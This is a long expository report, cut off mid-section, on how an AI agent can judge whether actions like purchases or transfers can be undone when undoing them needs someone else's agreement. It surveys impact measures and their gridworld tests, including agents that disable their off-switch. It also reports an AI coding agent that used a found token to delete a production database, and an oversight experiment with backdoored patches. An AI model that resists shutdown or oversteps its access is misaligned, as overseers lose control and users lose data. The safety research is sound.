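# Reversibility that depends on other people agreeing to undo an action

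## When undoing an action takes someone else's agreement

An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects. Sometimes the person who acted can do this alone, as when a writer spoils a document and restores it from a backup. Many other actions can be undone only if someone else agrees. A shopper who regrets a purchase can take the item back to the shop, but the money now belongs to the seller, who may refuse to return it. Undoing a bank transfer, a signed contract, a resignation or an account closure also depends on someone else's agreement.

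When an action can be undone only if another person or institution agrees, estimating how reversible it is partly means predicting how they will respond to the request. People have always made such predictions informally. AI agents now place orders, move money and delete data for their users, so the people who build or supervise them have to make these predictions explicit.

An *undo route* is a way of reversing an action's effects, such as a refund, an appeal or the recall of a transfer, and one action may have several. The *deciding party* is the person or institution that must agree or act for the route to work. Most routes close after a while, and the *undo window* is the time a route stays open.

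### Restoration and compensation

*Restoration* is a return to the earlier state itself. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which proposes classifying AI agents' actions by how far a user can recover from them, sets three requirements for restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must already have the power to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private file with a backup meets all three. A payment is well recorded in the bank statement, but it fails the second requirement because whoever made it can't reverse it alone.

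An undo that needs nobody's permission can still harm someone else. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the saved copy. Every time, this brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work.

*Compensation* is a payment or other act that makes up for a change without removing it. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long database job into shorter transactions and, if the job failed halfway, running "compensating transactions" to repair the part already done. *A trace semantics for long-running transactions* (Butler, Hoare and Ferreira, 2005) explained that a computer can't always go back to a saved copy, because a long job may have dealt with people and firms outside the system, and "the real world cannot be check-pointed". Its example is an online bookshop that debits a customer and then discovers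 that one of the books is out of print. The shop credits the money and sends a letter of apology, which corrects the balance but leaves the customer without the book.

Butler and colleagues pair each action with its own compensation. In their model of an order, booking a courier is paired with cancelling the courier, and if the customer fails a credit check, the firm cancels. The model leaves out whether the courier company accepts the cancellation, which is reasonable for a theory of software, but that agreement is what matters here.

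The *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), in the Centre for International Law's text, require a state that has wronged another to first restore the earlier situation, unless this is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit. The state must then compensate for any damage that restoration does not make good. Ordinary undos also tend to mix restoration and compensation. Store credit for a returned item is compensation. A refund comes close to restoration, since one dollar is as good as another, but the buyer doesn't get back the afternoon spent returning the item.

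### Three grades of undo

Ways to undo an action also differ in how much say the deciding party has. In a *unilateral undo*, the agent can reverse the action alone, whatever anyone else does. In an *undo by right*, the deciding party has a duty to reverse the action, but may delay or fail to do so. In an *undo by request*, the deciding party is free to refuse.

The same jumper can fall under either of the last two, depending on where the customer bought it. According to the UK government's guidance for traders, *Accepting returns and giving refunds*, a shop owes nothing to a customer who saw an item, bought it in person and no longer wants it, so any refund is a favour. A customer who ordered online can cancel without giving a reason within 14 days of receiving the item, has another 14 days to send it back, and must get the money within 14 days of the seller receiving it. This is an undo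 by right with a two-week undo window, but the customer can be without the money for about six weeks.

The grade of an undo determines what kind of evidence is needed to estimate how likely it is. For an undo by right, the main risks are delay and default. An undo by request depends on someone being willing to agree. The grade alone does not settle the likelihood, since a department store that wants its customers back may grant nearly every refund it could refuse, while a seller close to bankruptcy may owe a refund and never pay it. The scale that Waghmare and Sufi propose does not separate undos by right from undos by request. Its fourth class, "hard to recover", covers any recovery that requires a human or an outside process, so it can include both a refund the seller owes and a refund the seller might grant out of kindness.

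### Permitting the undo and carrying it out

A deciding party may have to permit the undo, perform it, or both. Withdrawing a resignation needs only permission. The UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023) that an employee who has given notice cannot take it back unless the employer agrees. Once the employer agrees, nothing more has to be done. The online refund needs only performance, since the seller must send the money whether or not it agrees. Reversing a mistaken wire transfer needs both, because the receiving bank has to agree to give up the money and then return it.

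When the party that must agree to an undo also has to carry it out, it must be both willing and able, and an outsider may struggle to tell which is missing. In April 2026, an AI coding agent working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, found an access token on a user's machine and used it to delete the company's production database at Railway, a cloud host. Railway's first messages indicated that it could not recover the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Railway recovered the data within days. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not customers have set up their own.

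Other customers did worse. In *Postgress volume lost*, the forum user antjanlaban (2026), who had made the same kind of deletion request on the wrong volume on 13 April, asked for any snapshot at all. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A copy quite possibly existed, given what Abdelwahab wrote about disaster backups two weeks later. Another customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, had destroyed data with a command inside the database and asked for the same help, citing the PocketOS rescue. The answer on the forum was that Railway's safeguards covered deletions of whole volumes and that it could not roll back individual queries: "It's not about willingness to help". That may well be true, but PocketOS had also heard that recovery was impossible before its rescue, so an initial "we can't"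 doesn't establish that the data is unrecoverable.

Recovering the data undid only part of the harm to PocketOS's customers. It did not reverse the 30-hour outage listed in the OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Railway then began delaying deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made through its website. Customers can cancel a deletion during that time. They still rely on Railway's servers to do this, but nobody at Railway has to agree, so in practice an undo by request has become a unilateral one for those 48 hours.

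### Finality as a probability

The Federal Reserve describes settlement on Fedwire, its system for transfers between banks, as "immediate, final and irrevocable". But Patrick McKenzie argues in *Finality does not exist in payments* that hardly any payment is final in the layman's sense. He writes that professionals can think of finality as a probability distribution that depends on the payment system, the facts of the transaction, the parties' relationship, and the governing law.

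When a bank sends a wire to the wrong account, an operations employee calls a counterpart at the receiving bank, and the two agree within minutes to void the transfer. The sending bank then provides a short document called a "hold harmless", promising to cover the receiving bank if the state later decides that they acted improperly. This is compatible with the Federal Reserve's description of wires as "irrevocable", which fairly describes what the sending bank can do alone. The reversals McKenzie describes depend on the receiving bank's cooperation, which reputable domestic banks generally give each other.

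His four factors explain why two payments on the same system can differ so much in how likely they are to be returned. A wire sent to another large company because of a typing error has a good chance of coming back, while a wire to a thief has a much worse chance, even though the form, fee and bank may be identical. McKenzie also judges the risk of unintended finality to be materially higher for international wires, partly because banks don't all trust one another equally.

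Treating finality as a distribution also brings in time, since the chance that the money has come back can be estimated for a day, a month, or ever. McKenzie's extreme case is a transfer of about $70 million in Bitcoin in 2016. The Bitcoin protocol is supposed to make a reversal vanishingly unlikely after an hour, and a reversal through the protocol was that unlikely. But the US government reversed part of the transfer in 2022 by means outside the software. An estimate that considers only the most obvious way to undo an action will be too low. However, a reversal that takes several federal agencies more than five years is little help to someone who needs the money for rent.

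McKenzie's essay draws on experience and offers a way to think about reversibility, but it doesn't give reversal rates for different kinds of payment.

### Arendt on forgiveness

Hannah Arendt made a more general version of this point much earlier, in *The Human Condition* (1958). She uses the phrase "predicament of irreversibility" for people's inability to undo what they have done, even when they could not have known what they were doing. Her remedy is forgiveness from others, and she writes that "no one can forgive himself". The deepest reason she gives is that people forgive a deed for the sake of the person who did it, and nobody can see themselves as others do. She also warns that no such remedy exists when science and technology act directly on nature, where, in this report's terms, there is no deciding party to ask.

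Arendt writes that revenge is an automatic reaction that one can expect and even calculate, whereas "the act of forgiving can never be predicted". She means something more demanding than granting a refund or an account appeal. Her forgiver acts afresh and releases both people from the consequences of the deed, while a manager who takes back a toaster is mostly following habit, instructions and an idea of what complaints cost. Even if no one could predict what a particular manager would do on a particular day, the share of such requests that managers grant could still be fairly steady, so it may be possible to estimate.

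Arendt pairs forgiving with promising, her remedy for the uncertainty of the future, and the pair fits two ways of undoing an action fairly well. Asking someone to agree to an undo resembles asking forgiveness, since the other person decides freely after the action. A returns policy is a promise, since the seller has agreed beforehand to accept returns, and the buyer can rely on that while still choosing what to buy.

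### States, actions and values

A few ideas from planning theory make this precise enough to calculate with. A *state* describes everything about the situation that the model includes, such as whether the parcel has shipped and who has the money. An *action* is something the agent can do in certain states, with one or more possible outcomes. A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to states, so it specifies what to do whatever the outcome.

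Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, calculate the cost of undoing an action, using an online shopping agent as an example. Every step costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. Taking an item out of the cart therefore costs 1. Once the agent has placed the order, getting back to having the item in the cart costs at least 3 if the parcel hasn't shipped (cancel, search, add to cart) and at least 12 if it has. They suggest that an agent might fill carts freely but get a human's approval before placing an order with a high reversal cost.

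Models of this kind list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. In the shopping example, the return also succeeds whenever the agent tries it, because the seller takes no actions in the model. Representing a seller who might refuse requires *transition probabilities*. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, given that the agent takes action a in state s.

One also needs a goal, which scores what happens along the way. The *value* of an action under that goal is the average score the agent can expect if it takes the action now and does as well as it can afterwards:

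Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The term r is the score gained or lost in that step, and V(s′) is the highest score the agent can expect from s′ onwards. Suppose a shopper wants $50 back for a jumper, the trip to the shop costs $4 in time and fares, and the shop grants 60% of such requests. If money is the only goal, asking has a value of 0.6 × 50 − 4 = $26. If the shop had to agree and always paid, the value would be $46. Under another goal, such as staying on good terms with the shopkeeper, the same request might have a negative value.

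### A camera at two prices

A buying agent is told to buy a particular camera. One seller offers it for $800 and accepts returns within 30 days. Another offers the same camera for $740, but all sales are final unless a manager agrees to an exception. The user might turn out not to want the camera, perhaps because their lenses don't fit it.

At the first seller, the undo is by right, with an undo window of 30 days. At the second, it is by request, and the manager has to permit the refund before the shop issues it. (This assumes that no consumer law overrides the second seller's terms, as UK law would for many online purchases.) The cheaper offer is certain to save $60, but it is harder to judge what the buyer gives up, because nobody has told the agent how often the manager agrees to refunds. The $740 purchase can be undone only if the manager consents, so the agent can't assume that it is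 either reversible or irreversible.

To compare the two offers, or to judge any other action that someone else must help to undo, an estimate has to answer these questions in order:

1. Who can refuse? This means finding the undo routes, the deciding party for each, and whether that party is free to say no.
2. How often does that party refuse requests like this one, and how often does it agree and then fail to deliver?
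3. Why does it refuse? A refusal rate from the past is a poor guide if the reasons behind it don't apply to the present request, or if many agents start asking at once.
4. What number follows, once the estimate has allowed for every route, its window, and the losses that even a successful undo leaves behind?
5. What should the agent do with that number: go ahead, ask its user first, or get the other party's agreement to an undo before acting?

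## What state-based impact measures report about such actions

AI safety researchers have tried to measure how much an agent disturbs its surroundings, so that a designer can subtract that amount from the agent's reward. A *state-based impact measure* does this by comparing what the agent can still reach or achieve after an action with what it could have reached or achieved otherwise. Two prominent examples are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP). Neither has a separate term for other people, so a seller who may refuse a refund enters the calculation only through the transition probabilities. Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a forerunner of their own classes, alongside gates that block an AI agent's risky tool calls before they run.

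### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state to another. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γ_r^N

Here N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. If γ_r is 1, R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y under any policy. For a shopper who has bought a camera and wants to undo the purchase, this is the chance of getting a refund using the best available way of seeking one.

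The measure then averages the losses over all states:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The current state is s_t, the baseline state is s′_t, and the sum runs over all |S| states s. Because of the max, a state that has become easier to reach doesn't make up for one that has become harder. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β × d_RR, where the designer chooses the weight β.

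A simpler measure would check only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the flaw in this with a grid in which the agent must push a box out of its way. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push the box back, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact original state. The simpler measure therefore penalizes this move as much as pushing the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. Relative reachability penalizes the corner move more because that move makes many more states unreachable.

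The measured impact also depends on the baseline, the state used for comparison. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from changing anything. In one toy example, sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes it off the belt. An *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. An agent that earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt then puts the vase back to break, because the vase broke in the baseline world. A *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, so each action counts once and the agent gains nothing by cancelling it out later.

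### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures impact using goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a primary reward function R, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary reward functions, each representing a goal. Q_i(s, a) is the value Q(s, a) from the planning model above, calculated for auxiliary goal i with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

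PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE is the total the agent could attain across the auxiliary goals if it did nothing now. Dividing the penalty by SCALE keeps the result from depending on the units of those goals. The weight λ ≥ 0 loosely expresses how much the designer suspects that R is wrong. In the paper's test grids, reaching the goal ends the episode and brings every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals SCALE and the agent nets 1 − λ, so it never finishes its task if λ is above 1.

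The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designer wanted. Turner and colleagues argue that abilities are correlated, so a robot that breaks expensive equipment becomes worse at many jobs at once, probably including the intended one. Relative reachability is roughly the special case that has one auxiliary goal per state, gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state, and penalizes only losses.

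AUP penalizes an agent for becoming more capable because people must remain able to correct it. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so avoiding shutdown raises every Q_i compared with doing nothing, and a penalty that counted only losses would be zero. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the earlier post in which Alexander Turner proposed AUP, gives a broader reason. Spending resources on one goal leaves less for others, while gathering power helps with nearly all of them, and Turner counts both as impact.

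A single-step comparison can miss most of a delayed effect. If an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, it can do nothing at the first and still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately looks little different from waiting. With γ = 0.996, the penalty under a goal of staying on is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. To correct this, a *rollout* simulates several steps of inaction, once after the action and once after the no-op, and compares the auxiliary values at the end.

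### The 2019 gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested these design choices by changing them one at a time on five small grids. The agent should reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner in Options, without bumping into a pacing human in Damage, and without disabling its off-switch in Correction. In Offset, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back, and in Interference, it should let a pallet reach the person it is heading for. The AUP agents had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, though as few as five were enough. Most agents had perfect models of their grids and planned nine steps ahead.

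| Agent | Design | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | stepwise inaction baseline, gains and losses, rollouts | none |
| Decrease AUP | counts losses only | Correction |
| Inaction AUP | compares with never having acted | Offset |
| Starting state AUP | compares with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| Model-free AUP | learns by trial and error, without rollouts | Correction |
| Relative reachability | inaction baseline, losses only | Correction, Offset |
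| Standard | no penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

Relative reachability failed because of its baseline and because it ignored gains. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if both were changed. The results are good evidence for the design of the penalty, but they provide little evidence about consent because nobody in these grids makes decisions. One person paces up and down, another stands in the path of a pallet, and a timer triggers shutdown.

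### Calibrating the penalty for stronger agents

In AUP, the designer chooses λ. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the useful range can be narrow. A designer who lowers λ step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works. They keep AUP's sum of absolute differences but replace the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be AI models weaker than the agent. After each decision they update the weight:

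λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η × (ℓ_t − α)

The loss ℓ_t measures how badly the last decision turned out on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average loss the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a bad outcome and slightly bolder after a good one.

In the main test, a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote patches for 300 real software issues. For each issue, its most thorough patch had a 50% chance of carrying a secret instruction to insert a vulnerability. Ten smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers scored the patches, each seeing only a few of the project's files. With targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the share of issues that ended with a compromised patch was 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0%, respectively. At the 5% target, the chosen patches solved 14.3% of the issues, compared with 29.0% when the agent ignored the overseers and 12.0% when it always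 took the minimal safe patch.

Overman and Bayati also compared this with ordinary fixed-λ AUP in a grid where the risk of harming wildlife rises and falls with the seasons. The rates of harm were nearly equal, at about 22.5% and 22.9% of steps, but the fixed-weight agent received a reward of 62 and the adjusted-weight agent received 70. The fixed-weight agent waited too much in winter, when there was little wildlife to harm.

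This method suits refunds poorly because the agent learns of refusals late. If it learns of every loss within D decisions, the average loss stays below α plus [(λ̄ − λ_0)/η + D + 1]/(t + 1), where λ_0 is the starting weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the agent always falls back on its safe default. For an agent that makes 50 purchases a week and may wait four weeks to hear that a seller has refused, D is 200. The delay alone then adds 20 percentage points to the guaranteed ceiling after 1,000 purchases and 2 points after 10,000. That may suit a large purchasing department, but it offers a household very little. According to the paper, a limit on the long-run average is also a poor defence against rare disasters.

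### A refund as an AUP penalty

In the example of the camera whose seller makes refunds only as an exception, we can assume that the only auxiliary goal is to hold the cash at the end and that there is no discounting. Doing nothing is worth 1 under this goal because the agent keeps the money. Buying the camera is worth p, the probability that the seller refunds it, because the agent can't get the cash back any other way. The penalty is |p − 1|, or 1 − p, and SCALE is 1.

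So AUP accounts for the other party, provided that its model has p right. If the seller with a 30-day returns policy gives a refund 98% of the time, buying there has a penalty of 0.02. If the manager at the cheaper shop agrees 60% of the time, the penalty there is 0.4. The designer doesn't have to label either purchase reversible or irreversible, which is an advantage over the planner's two categories of weak reversibility, where some course of events leads back, and strong reversibility, where a policy guarantees it. The penalty can also be used directly in a decision. If buying is worth 0.2 to the task and λ is 0.5, the purchase scores 0.2 − 0.5 × (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 0.6.

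A coarser rule loses this information. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the risks of agents' actions. Under its definition, an action has side effects if it changes certain outside things, such as a financial ledger, and the change can't be reversed freely and instantly "by the agent alone" within agreed limits of time and cost. Its examples include payments, orders and refunds. The rule is sensible when nobody has any estimate of p, but it puts both camera purchases in the same category.

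A defender of AUP can fairly attribute a wrong p to the model rather than the measure. Two of the problems below, hidden reasons and people who adapt, involve a wrong p. Undo windows that close, pressure, and burdens on the other party cause problems even when every probability is correct.

### When the undo window is closing

Suppose the agent has bought the wrong camera and today is the last day to ask for a refund. The cash goal is worth p if the agent asks and falls to 0 if it does nothing. AUP penalizes gains relative to doing nothing, so PENALTY for asking is p. (This goal contributes nothing to SCALE, which has to come from other auxiliary goals.) Letting the window close has no penalty, because doing nothing never has one. Counting only losses would remove the penalty for asking, but the losses-only variant of AUP is the one that resisted shutdown.

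Rollouts have a related fault. Suppose each step is a day and the model inserts nine days of inaction after the purchase. With a 30-day window, the agent can still ask for its money back afterwards, and the penalty is 1 − p as before. With a seven-day window, the window closes before the model compares values, so the penalty is 1 even if the shop refunds everyone who asks. Lindner and colleagues object to inaction rollouts in general, because during one an agent that has jumped can't plan its landing. They suggest trying other policies in the rollout, such as the agent's current one. For purchases, that would mean predicting whether the agent will send the camera back in time.

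### What the state leaves out

The manager's answer may depend on things the model doesn't track, such as how often this customer returns goods or why they want to return this one. Suppose a shop grants 90% of requests from customers who rarely return anything and 30% of requests from those who often do, and gets equal numbers of requests from each group. A model without the customer's history uses 60% for everyone, which gives a penalty of 0.4 when it should be 0.1 for the first group and 0.7 for the second.

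Repeated requests make the error worse. If the state records only that the buyer has the camera and the shop has the money, the state after a refusal is the same as the state before the request. A model fitted to polite first requests, of which the shop grants 30%, will therefore also give every later request a 30% chance. Ten requests would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. AUP assumes the best policy, which here is to keep asking, so the penalty drops to 0.03. A real manager who refused because the box is open will refuse again for the same reason.

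The repair is a richer state that includes the customer's record, earlier refusals and the reasons for them. Where the agent can't observe these things, it can hold beliefs about them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP in this way for agents that must accept correction and shutdown:

BeliefAUP = (1/k) × Σ |E_b[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)]|

S is the hidden state, b is the agent's belief about it before acting, b′ is its belief afterwards, E is the expected value under that belief, and the u_i are the k auxiliary utilities. If the manager is equally likely to be lenient (a 90% chance of a refund) or strict (a 30% chance), the expected refund chance is 60%. The penalty for buying is then 0.4, which correctly matches the 40% chance of not getting a refund.

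Read literally, though, the formula also penalizes the agent for learning bad news. If the agent has already bought the camera, writes to the shop and learns that the manager is strict, its expected chance of a refund falls from 0.6 to 0.3. That adds a penalty of 0.3 although only the agent's knowledge has changed, which discourages the agent from asking. A designer would want to compare the beliefs the agent could have after acting and after not acting, given the same information.

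Adding detail also has drawbacks. Lindner and colleagues, following Armstrong and Levinstein, warn that if states are too fine-grained, the agent can base its decisions on irrelevant details. Dividing customers into more groups also leaves the model with fewer past refunds for each group. Customer history and the reason for the return seem worth including, but the manager's mood probably isn't.

### When people adapt to the agent

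An agent's own behaviour can make its model out of date, even if the model tracks the right things. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys cases in which a prediction changes the thing predicted. For example, if enough drivers follow a forecast of the fastest route, that route becomes congested. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to agents that make a series of decisions, where the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy.

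Suppose a shop grants a share of refund requests equal to 0.8 − 0.05n, where n is the number this agent makes each month. Suppose also that the agent buys more when it expects refunds, so that n is ten times its estimate of p. Data from before the agent arrived give an estimate of 0.8, so the agent makes eight requests and the shop grants only 40% of them. With an estimate of 0.4, the agent makes four requests and the shop grants 60%. Successive estimates are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, and they settle near 0.53, where the estimate equals the share the shop grants. The original model gave a purchase an AUP penalty of 0.2, but the penalty should have been about 0.47.

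The fix is to model the shop's response, so that p depends on the agent's general behavior as well as its present request. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* concentrates on repeated retraining, as in this example, and does not model the responder as having a utility function, so it needs no theory of the shopkeeper. But the agent has to experience the bad months to learn from them, and if the shop reacted twice as strongly, the estimates would never converge. Retraining also doesn't help with a one-off sale of a house.

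### Consent under pressure

AUP's values assume that the agent pursues each auxiliary goal as well as it can, by any means in the model. Suppose asking politely gets a refund 30% of the time, and pressure, such as a threat to flood the shop with fake reviews, gets one 80% of the time. After buying, the cash goal is worth 0.8 because the best policy is to threaten, so the penalty is 0.2. If the agent could only ask politely, the penalty would be 0.7. Even though the model's probabilities are all correct, the purchase counts as more reversible because the manager gives in to threats.

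The auxiliary goals only set the penalty, so an AUP agent won't necessarily threaten anyone, but the penalty can lead it to worse choices. Given two sellers who respond equally to polite requests, AUP favours the one who is easier to bully. If the shop will hear only one request, doing nothing today keeps the option of a threat tomorrow, worth 0.8, while a polite request uses up the chance and is worth 0.3. The polite request therefore has a penalty of 0.5 and the threat has none.

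The fix is to count only free and informed consent. One way is to list forbidden tactics and calculate Q_i over the policies that don't use them. This is easy to understand and gives the right penalty of 0.7 here, but a capable agent may have tactics that nobody listed. Another way is to change the auxiliary goal to "hold the cash at the end, returned by someone who was free to refuse and had not been deceived". A refund obtained by threats then scores zero, but the state has to include how the agent obtained the refund.

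Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs might be. They score each action as if the delicate part had turned out as it would have under some default action. The score therefore excludes any benefit the agent gets by changing the delicate part, which removes the agent's incentive to change it.

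In the refund case, the delicate part is the manager's willingness to give a refund, and the natural default is a courteous and accurate request, which the manager would grant 30% of the time. If a threat is scored with this willingness held fixed, it produces a refund only in the cases where the manager would have agreed anyway. The value after buying is therefore 0.3, and the penalty is 0.7.

The result depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default is silence, the manager never considers a refund, and the method gives no credit even for a polite request. If the default is a request without reasons, the method also ignores honest persuasion, such as showing that the camera doesn't fit the buyer's lenses. The default should therefore include the true reasons for asking. Undoing an action by legal right needs different treatment, because reminding a seller of a legal deadline isn't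 coercion, even if the seller would rather keep the money.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. First, an agent with no incentive to influence someone may still do so. For example, an agent acting for a large customer might intimidate a small supplier without aiming to. Second, experiments alone can't identify the quantities the method needs when effects extend beyond a single time step, so the designer has to supply a causal model of how the manager decides. In practice, that model may be little better than a guess. Even so, a rough guess at what a manager would freely agree to seems a better basis for p than a precise record of what managers have given up under threat.

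### What the undo costs the other party

Suppose now that the shop must take the camera back, so p = 1. Buying it for a weekend and returning it has no penalty under the cash goal, but the shop is left with an opened box that it must sell for, say, $140 less. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner first considers impact as change in what humanity can attain, then uses the agent's abilities as a proxy, because that is simpler and, Turner argues, produces better behaviour. The proxy works well where the agent and everyone else need the same things, such as an unbroken floor, but badly for a refund, which gives the agent back exactly what the shop loses. A designer could add "the shop has a sealed camera to sell" to the auxiliary goals. AUP would then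 measure how well the agent could bring that about, perhaps by buying another camera for the shop, but it still wouldn't measure the owner's own prospects.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to the agent's reward:

r_value(s, a, s′) = α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not a final state

r_value(s, a, s′) = α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′), if s′ is final

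The agent's own reward is r₁. Each V is a possible value function for others, giving the future reward they can expect after the agent finishes in state s′, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ are the weights the agent gives to itself and to others. If the weekend with the camera is worth $20 to the user, and α₁ and γ are 1, buying and returning it scores 20 − 140α₂, so the agent should leave the camera in the shop if α₂ is above one seventh.

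Their main test is a grid in which two agents each need the only key to a factory. When the first agent cares only about itself, it leaves with the key. With any positive α₂ it returns the key on its way out, and with larger values it also carries materials for the next agent. In a version where both agents act at once, using a similar formula, the selfish agent scores −24 and the other −123. Once α₂ exceeds about 0.011, the first agent returns the key, and the scores become −25 and −33. Such a small α₂ is enough because returning the key loses the first agent only one point and saves the other 90. Above α₂ = 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, and the scores reverse to −33 and −25.

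Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list some serious limitations. The other agents follow fixed policies, so the earlier repair is also needed if the shop adapts. The method needs a realistic set of value functions but doesn't include a way to get one. People's gains and losses may also be on different scales. The camera example hides this by using dollars for everyone, but $140 matters more to a market trader than to a department store.

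Newer evidence from language-model agents also suggests that concern for others involves a trade-off. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for one another outside the intended workflow, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. A penalty on harm to the absent team cut the share of trap favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours the agents did also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Feedback that traced broken tests to the code responsible looked more promising, since it seemed to help agents find safer ways to do the favour. The equivalent for a shopping agent might be a report of what its returns cost the seller.

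### Armstrong's bucket of water

All of these repairs assume that the designer can say when an undo has succeeded. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that this depends on what people value. In his example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and the quickest way is to run through it, kicking a bucket of water into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. If people want only a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, the kick is hard to reverse. If the water is the last bathwater of a beloved husband who has died, refilling the bucket does not undo the kick.

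Turner replied that an AUP agent would walk around the bucket, since kicking it changes how well the agent could pursue most goals. Armstrong answered that avoidance can't be a general rule, because nearly every action is irreversible for somebody with unusual enough values, and an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. In his view, the robot should sometimes kick the bucket, and only human preferences determine when.

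Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability paper, answered that impact measures can include this information in two ways. The weight on the penalty can express how much the task matters compared with the water, so a designer whose robot is running to put out a fire would set it low. Weights on particular states or auxiliary goals can express how much the water itself matters. An agent can infer some of these preferences from how people have arranged the world before it acts, so designers needn't specify them all. Krakovna thought a measure could acceptably use human preferences as long as it needed less information about them than learning human values in full would require. Armstrong said they then agreed completely, since the claim had only been that such methods need some human preferences.

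That seems right, and it applies to undoing a sale. Someone who sells a spare phone and changes their mind will probably accept another of the same model. Someone who sells their grandmother's ring needs that ring back, and its full market price would compensate them without undoing the sale. The buyer and seller can also value the same return differently. A customer who brings back a camera thinks of it as unused, while the shop sees a broken seal. Krakovna's suggestion about inference helps a little, since a shelf of sealed boxes is some evidence that the shop cares about seals. It is much harder to infer from the shelf whether the manager would take back an opened box.

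## Model the other party as someone who chooses

The AUP calculations represented the manager who decides whether to take back a camera as a single probability, p. Sometimes that is all the agent has, but it treats the manager's answer as a chance event, when in fact the manager has options, refuses for a reason, and can refuse again tomorrow. So "this sale can be undone" is a different claim from "the buyer can undo this sale". Researchers in planning, logic and game theory have developed ways to distinguish the two.

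### Weak, strong and strong-cyclic reversibility

Many planning models describe an agent that always knows the current state but doesn't know which of several outcomes its next action will have. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means to undo an action in such a model. Suppose the agent acts in state s, and s′ is any state that might result. From s′, the agent follows a policy and stops when it reaches a state for which the policy prescribes no action.

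- The action is *weakly reversible* from s if some policy might stop at s, whichever s′ has occurred.
- The action is *strongly reversible* from s if some policy can stop only at s, whichever s′ has occurred, and never enters a state from which it can no longer reach s.

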